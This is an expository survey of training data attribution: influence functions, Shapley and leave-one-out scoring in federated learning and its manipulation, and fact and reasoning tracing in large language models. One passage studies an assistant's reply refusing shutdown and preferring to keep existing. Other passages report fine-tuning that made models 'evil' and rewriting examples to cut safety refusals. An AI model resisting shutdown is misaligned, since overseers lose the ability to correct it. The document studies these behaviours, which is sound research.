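A participant's examples form a group fixed in advance, so nobody has to search for it. Koh and colleagues valued the crowdworkers who wrote the 392,702 training examples of MultiNLI, a test of whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. For a logistic regression model, the sum of each worker's influence estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of leaving out all of that worker's examples. One worker had written 35,000 examples, but the number of examples did not predict a worker's influence. Workers who improved performance on some genres of text lowered it on others, so their ranking depended on the mix of genres in the test data.

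In a second case, each group held the examples labelled by one automatic rule, and the model detected whether a chemical causes a disease. A rule's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled, but not with its accuracy. Each rule gave all its examples the same label, so removing a rule's examples also changed the balance between the two labels. A participant whose data come mostly from one class could look influential for the same reason.

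Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for 22 UK health centres whose patients' data trained models to predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of patients with and without a later diagnosis did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this explains the negative value. The evidence is weak, because the colon cancer data covered only 3,180 patients, an average of 145 per centre, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Nottingham's records may also be accurate despite the negative value, since data can describe a centre's own patients well but make predictions worse for everyone else.

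### Scoring participants in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train copies of a shared model on their own data without sharing it. In each round, every participant sends a server its update, which is the change in its copy's parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging, and applies the result to the shared model.

Leave-one-participant-out retraining repeats training without one participant. A faster version reuses the updates from a single run. In each round, the server leaves out each participant's update in turn, combines the rest, and records how the resulting model's performance differs from that of the model built from all the updates. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a similar shortcut for Shapley values, which tests every combination of updates in each round. With ten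 participants, it tests 1,024 combinations per round, compared with 11 models for leave-one-out. Neither shortcut accounts for how the other participants' later updates would have changed if one participant had been absent from the start.

LOO overlooks interactions between participants' data, as *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) points out. It also overlooks interactions between single examples.

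*On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes another approach, which scores each participant by the cosine similarity between its update and the combined update. This needs no test data and only one dot product per participant, but it measures agreement with the other participants, who may be wrong or may all have the same data.

In this example, a model has two parameters, both starting at 0. The query loss is half the squared distance from the parameters to the point (1, 1). Three hospitals have similar data on a common disease, and each sends the update (1, 0). A fourth has the only data on a rare disease and sends (0, 1). The average update is (0.75, 0.25). The last row of the table shows the case where the fourth hospital instead has wrong labels and sends (0, −1).

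| Participant | Similarity to combined update | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital with common data | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| Hospital with rare data | 0.32 | +0.19 |
| Hospital with wrong labels | 0.32 | −0.31 |

The three redundant hospitals have high similarity because together they largely determine the average. Their individual removal effects are slightly negative, because the other two supply the same update and removing one gives the rare data more weight. Yet removing all three would raise the query loss by 0.19, as much as removing the hospital with rare data. Similarity measures only how much an update differs from the majority, so the rare and the mislabelled data have the same score, although the rare data is the most helpful contribution and the mislabelled data the most harmful.

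LOO distinguishes between them only if the test data cover the rare disease. If the query loss instead measured the distance to (1, 0), removing the hospital with rare data would lower the loss by 0.06, so that hospital would appear harmful.

A server with suitable test data can compare each update with the direction that lowers the query loss, rather than with the combined update. In the example, this gives the rare data a similarity of 0.95 and the wrongly labelled data −0.98. The cosine scores that matched retraining in Isonuma and Titov's experiment with mixtures of four datasets use the same idea. Influence functions computed with LiSSA did much worse in the mixture where the task was to give the next number, where their ranking of the datasets had a Spearman correlation of −0.6 with the ranking from leaving out each dataset.

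### How participants can manipulate scores

Participants in federated learning control their own updates, so they can change their scores without changing their data. In the example, the hospital with wrong labels can triple its update to (0, −3). This pulls the average towards its update and raises its similarity from 0.32 to 0.71, while the query loss rises from 0.81 to 1.56. The hospital with rare data can raise its similarity from 0.32 to 1 by sending (1, 0) like the other hospitals. The model then learns nothing about the rare disease, and the query loss rises from 0.31 to 0.5. Limiting the length of updates would prevent the tripling but not the copying.

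Participants can also manipulate LOO scores by merging. A and B each have a LOO value of 0 as separate participants, but if they register as one, their joint value is 1. The merged participant's Shapley and Banzhaf values would also be 1, but this equals the sum of A's and B's separate values, so they would gain nothing by merging.

*On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* finds that attackers can raise their own scores or lower those of others. The scores also depend on how the server combines the updates, so honest participants' rankings can change even if their data stays the same. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) considers participants who manipulate LOO scores by misreporting their marginal contributions. It proposes a scheme in which participants cannot change their own scores but can still lower those of others.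 If participants share a fixed budget in proportion to their scores, lowering a rival's score increases the attacker's payment.

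## Which texts gradient methods rank highest in language models

To check influence scores for a large language model without retraining it, researchers often read the top-ranked texts and judge whether they make sense. For a question about a country's capital, they would expect texts that name the capital. Gradient methods often rank other texts higher, and it is not obvious whether the ranking is wrong or those texts influenced the answer more.

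### Shared words and shared themes

In one query that Grosse and colleagues studied, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing".

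For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared themes with the query but few words. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar shift towards abstraction in programming, mathematics and the effect of texts in one language on queries in another.

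"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that influence was spread over many sequences, so a typical output does not come from memorising a handful of texts. When a model played a role, the most influential texts showed or described similar behaviour, which the paper interprets as a sign of imitation rather than planning.

A training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For a prompt that asks for the capital of France and the completion "Paris", this pattern implies that "The capital of France is Paris" would score high and "Paris is the capital of France" would score close to zero, although both state the same fact. Language models learn to predict later words from earlier ones, so only the first sentence trains the model to produce "Paris" after "France".

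These observations come from reading selected examples, and readers can easily find a common theme in a list of texts after seeing it. The influence scores also came from pretrained models, while the assistant in the dialogue was fine-tuned.

### Texts that state a fact

Facts allow a stricter test, because researchers can check whether a text states the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. On average, only 2.5 of these sentences stated a given fact.

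The rankings were judged by two measures. The first was how close to the top a sentence stating the fact appeared. The second, the tail-patch score, was how much the probability of the correct answer rose after the trained model was trained for one more step on a top-ranked text, averaged over the top ten texts.

BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding ones that raised the probability of the answer. Many of TrackStar's top texts supported more general expectations, such as what kind of answer a relation takes or which names are common, without stating the fact.

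The tail-patch score measures the effect of one extra training step, which is close to what a gradient dot product predicts. It may therefore favour gradient methods over keyword search, and it does not show how the model would differ if the text had been left out of training from the start.

Finding a fact among millions of sentences is also much harder than earlier tests suggested. Chang and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always ranks first and ½ if the highest-ranked such sentence always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 distractor sentences and 0.001 on the full set. They attribute this largely to TRAK's lack of normalisation and the output function it differentiates.

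Keyword search can also score highest on the second kind of test. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-type model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and used 25 passages generated by the model as queries. They took one training step on the top-ranked texts and recorded the relative change in the query's probability, in either direction.

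| Texts used in the step | Random | TrackStar | BM25 | DABGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 3.9% | 159.1% | 133.8% |
| Top 10 | 8.8% | 8.9% | 57.0% | 77.7% |

A probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so an average change of 159% must include large increases. TrackStar's top ten texts had hardly more effect than random ones. This may differ from Chang and colleagues' result partly because the queries were generated passages, which can share a lot of wording with the training data and so suit keyword search. Berdoz and colleagues also left out the part of TrackStar that uses the queries to suppress features they all share.

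Unlike most methods, DABGO measures how training on the generated text (the query) changes the model's loss on each training text. It trains two copies of the model, one to make the query more likely and one to make it less likely, and ranks the training texts by how much their losses differ between the two copies. This assumes, as the gradient dot product does, that the query affects a training text about as much as the training text affects the query. The paper that introduced DABGO includes a retraining test on literary texts with only four queries. Removing DABGO's top 20, 50 or 100 texts raised the query loss more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a search based on text embeddings.

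### Facts compared with reasoning

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The study used 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

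These percentages may understate how well the method traces facts. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and a document containing the right answer does not necessarily support a wrong one. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data, which may have left out some of the most relevant ones.

The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even when they were in the sample. Instead, the top documents often showed how to solve that type of problem. For most questions about the slope of a line, several of the top 100 documents gave the procedure in code or mathematical notation. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas each factual question had a mostly separate set of influential documents. Code was overrepresented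 among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents.

Ruis and colleagues checked their method by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading tasks. Removing the highest-scoring documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the scores for fine-tuning data, but no one repeated the test for pretraining, which involves far more data.

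The effect of model size is unclear. Chang and colleagues found that influential texts were more likely to state the fact as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training continued. In Ruis and colleagues' study, the answer appeared in the top documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions but only 30% of the larger model's. The two models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions, so the drop may partly reflect the different questions.

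### Training with and without a pattern or fact

A ranking alone cannot show whether the model needed the texts at the top. *Under the Influence* describes a test that starts with texts known to matter. The researchers took all the training sentences that had a certain grammatical pattern or supported certain facts, and trained one model with them and one without. For queries that only the first model got right, a good influence method should rank those sentences near the top.

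The grammar tests covered four patterns, using pairs of sentences in which only one is correct. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. For facts, it had to rank the right answer first in three wordings. The models had GPT-2 architectures and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, or 4.8 billion from Wikipedia.

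The last column of the table gives the best result of three methods, measured as the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the withheld pattern or named both entities in the fact.

| What was withheld | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy with and without it | Precision in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 86% |
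| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0%, 54.0% | at most 51% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7%, 44.5% | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0%, 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | – | 18.8%, 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 20.5%, 17.3% | 26% |

A precision of 26% for facts is far better than chance. If 500 sentences supported a fact, they would make up only 0.01% of the 5 million in the pool. But about three-quarters of the sentences in a typical top ten still did not mention both entities.

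Precision was highest, at 86%, for quantifiers, the pattern that the filtered model handled best. Without training on the withheld sentences, the model still passed 91.3% of the quantifier tests, perhaps because the filter missed some examples. The 86% figure applies only to the few sentence pairs that the model got wrong.

All these figures come from ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence in a pair minus their influence on the incorrect one, which cancels out anything the two versions share. Someone investigating a real output usually has no such pair. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers, question order and facts, but was not enough for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative.

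K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity without a curvature correction was consistently the weakest. BM25 found the withheld sentences perfectly for reflexive pronouns, where "himself" and "herself" are different keywords, and matched the best gradient method for question order. It did worse on the rest. On facts, this was partly because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only the keywords "France" and "Germany", so BM25 can no longer search for "Paris". It improved substantially when the ranking used only the correct sentence, which makes its poor result on facts easier to reconcile with its success in Chang and colleagues' test.

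Some of the facts lost in the fact experiment may also have been lost for reasons unrelated to the withheld sentences, and no method could have traced those losses to the sentences. On Wikipedia, the full model recalled 261 facts that the filtered model did not. Overall accuracy fell by only about 103 facts, so the filtered model must have recalled roughly 158 that the full model did not. Some of these gains came from the removal of competing answers. Once "Warsaw" was rare in the training data, for example, "Prague" could become the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and the experiment used only one seed.

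### Why short texts ranked high

Only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia facts named both entities in the fact. Another 66% named just one, such as a sentence that mentions Paris but not France for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Some sentences expressed the relation without naming either entity, such as a statement about the capital of another country.

About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments named a correct entity. *Under the Influence* attributes their high rank to normalisation, which divides each gradient by its length.

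A text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. As a simplified example, suppose each token's gradient has length 1. Suppose also that the gradient of any token naming a relevant entity points in the same direction as the query's gradient, and that every other token's gradient is at right angles to that direction and to the gradients of all other tokens.

| Text | Relevant tokens | Dot product | Length of gradient | Normalised score |
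|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment of 4 tokens naming one entity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Sentence of 25 tokens naming one entity | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Sentence of 25 tokens naming both entities | 2 | 2 | 5.2 | 0.38 |

The dot product ranks the sentence with both entities highest. Normalisation puts the fragment first because the fragment contains little else. Dropping normalisation would bring back the outliers it suppresses, but comparing only texts of similar length would avoid the problem in this example.

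### Is indirect evidence an error?

A sentence that names only one entity may still help a model learn a fact. From such a sentence, the model can learn that Paris is a city, that Paris is in Europe, or that "Paris" is common in texts about government. *Under the Influence* finds similar indirect support for grammar. Sentences like "the boy hurt his knee" ranked high for "the boy hurt himself", and both require a pronoun that matches "boy".

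The retraining results suggest that indirect evidence may matter. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model retrained without them must have got most of its correct answers from other texts, from general expectations or from mentions that the filter missed. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that removing or anonymising mentions of an entity made models worse at learning facts about it.

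But the main test used only facts that the filtered model failed to learn from the remaining indirect evidence. A top ten that includes none of the withheld sentences therefore omits something the model probably needed, even if every text in it helped.

However, the scoring was stricter than the filter. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, the researchers had also withheld sentences that named only one of the two entities. These sentences counted as misses when they appeared in the top ten, although removing them could have caused the filtered model to fail. The precision for facts may therefore understate how often the method found texts that mattered.

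Evidence from grammar is also mixed. *Under the Influence* cites studies in which models learned a rare construction from related ones after researchers removed every direct example. It also cites a study by Oba and colleagues, who inserted invented words into the training text. Their models learned how to use a word from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

One could test this by removing the top-ranked sentences that name a particular entity, retraining, and comparing the result with a model retrained after removing equally many random sentences that name the same entity. If both removals had the same effect, the ranking would show only that mentions of the entity matter, and a keyword search could have found those sentences. The result matters less to someone who wants a source for a claim, because a text that never states the claim cannot be a source for it, however much it affected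 the model.

### Agreement between methods

If different methods measure the same thing, they should produce similar rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 5 tasks and 7 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They divided the methods into four families: those that use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and word overlap. For each combination of task and model, they scored 1,000 random training documents.

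Rankings agreed moderately within a family of methods but little between families, and the rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. This pattern changed little across models and tasks.

They also tested whether one method's scores could predict another's rankings. For each query, they drew random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression to predict which document the second method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other's rankings with more than 75% accuracy. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. Within the gradient family, accuracy was 56% for one pair of methods on a general instruction-following dataset.

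Gradient similarity and Hessian-corrected scores each predicted the other's choices well, yet the correlation between their rankings was negligible, which seems contradictory. If two methods put 75% of random pairs of documents in the same order, Kendall's tau between their rankings is 0.5. A negligible correlation is therefore hard to explain by Schoenegger and Roth's interpretation, that the methods agree about pairs of documents but not about the whole ranking.

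A more likely explanation is that the regression can give the scores a negative weight, so a method that ranks the documents in reverse order counts as a perfect predictor. If the Hessian correction kept the order for some queries and reversed it for others, the accuracy would be high while the average correlation stayed close to zero. Someone who replaced the Hessian-corrected score with one that takes less compute would not know whether the order was kept or reversed for a new query.

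Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that four of the methods ranked as most similar to one another. BM25 often matched instructions that appeared in prompts on many topics. Gradient and embedding methods more often grouped documents by the kind of response. For example, they grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff date. Both mention a limit on what the model will or can answer, though they share few words and no topic.

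### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the top examples

Retraining is more feasible for fine-tuning than for pretraining, so researchers can fine-tune models again to test whether highly ranked examples have the predicted effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They then selected the 2.5% predicted to encourage abstention most, which they call helpful, and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most, which they call harmful.

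Both groups contained questions that a model should not answer. One helpful example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that Alice is fictional. In one harmful example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response was a confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues retrained each model after deleting one of the groups or doubling its weight, keeping the data order the same. Deleting helpful examples, for instance, should have reduced abstention, and doubling their weight should have increased it. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the opposite direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent relationship either.

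They then kept the questions in the same examples but rewrote the responses as refusals, which had a much stronger effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
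| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the responses to encourage answering had the opposite effect. The gains in abstention came with some unnecessary refusals. For OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the researchers rewrote the harmful group.

The influence ranking found examples that were relevant to abstention, but it did not reliably predict the effect of changing their weight. The model may have learned the same behaviour from other examples, which would explain why deleting 2.5% of the data made little difference. Rewriting responses gives the model something new to learn instead of removing examples, and the remaining data cannot compensate in the same way. The success of rewriting does not show that the original responses caused the behaviour.

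On OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by influence produced larger and longer-lasting changes than selecting them by TRAK, gradient similarity or training loss. Luo and colleagues also selected examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of unanswerable questions. This was less effective at strengthening abstention, probably because many of those examples already had refusals as responses.

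The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B. The original model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a safety test. Deleting either the helpful or the harmful examples reduced the score to about 0.83, and deleting random examples reduced it to 0.81. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply with requests reduced it to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples. On another safety test, however, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the helpful ones, and more than rewriting the harmful ones, so much of the effect there came from the new responses rather than from which examples were selected.

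### Measuring a concept instead of a query loss

An influence ranking also depends on the quantity being influenced. The loss on a query covers every word in it, including words unrelated to the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces this loss with a measure of a single concept.

While a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that represents a concept such as cruelty or flattery. Let v be that direction, and let a(q, θ) be the dot product of v with the activations for the query q. The influence function then becomes

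change in a after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇a(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is the usual formula, with the gradient of the activation a in place of the gradient of the query loss. A training example that promotes the concept gets a negative value because removing it lowers the activation.

Suppose the query is a cruel answer full of legal vocabulary, and its probability depends three times as strongly on the legal vocabulary as on the cruelty. If the curvature is the same in both directions, a training text that teaches only legal vocabulary scores three times as high as one that teaches only cruelty. If the score instead measures influence on the activation for cruelty alone, the legal text gets zero.

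Kowal and colleagues found a similar difference for a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. They grouped the influential training texts by topic using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into patterns that people can label. The top topics included legal terms, tax relief and food under ordinary influence functions, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence.

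In most of the datasets tested, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45, although the methods differ only in the quantity they measure. Concept Influence tended to agree more closely with two simpler methods that also use v but need no inverse Hessian.

The rankings were tested on models fine-tuned on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The top-ranked examples were removed, the models were retrained, and another language model rated how "evil" their answers were. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence lowered the rating more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often made a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset.

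These results are much better than those Luo and colleagues got from deletion, but the task was easier. Half the examples in each dataset were deliberately harmful, so a method could succeed just by separating harmful examples from harmless ones. Removing a large share of the harmful examples also left fewer similar ones to take their place. Luo and colleagues deleted a small part of an ordinary fine-tuning dataset.

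The simplest alternative, Vector Filter, scores each example by the dot product of v with the example's own activations. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took about 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to approximate the inverse Hessian. Because Vector Filter measures only whether an example resembles the concept, it sometimes missed harmful examples that looked very different from the tested behaviour, such as mistakes in school mathematics, which do not resemble cruelty.

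On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, however, Vector Filter gave the best results. A model trained on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data. The filtered model's "evil" rating was 0.8 out of 100, compared with about 2.3 after training on all the data and 0.5 before fine-tuning.
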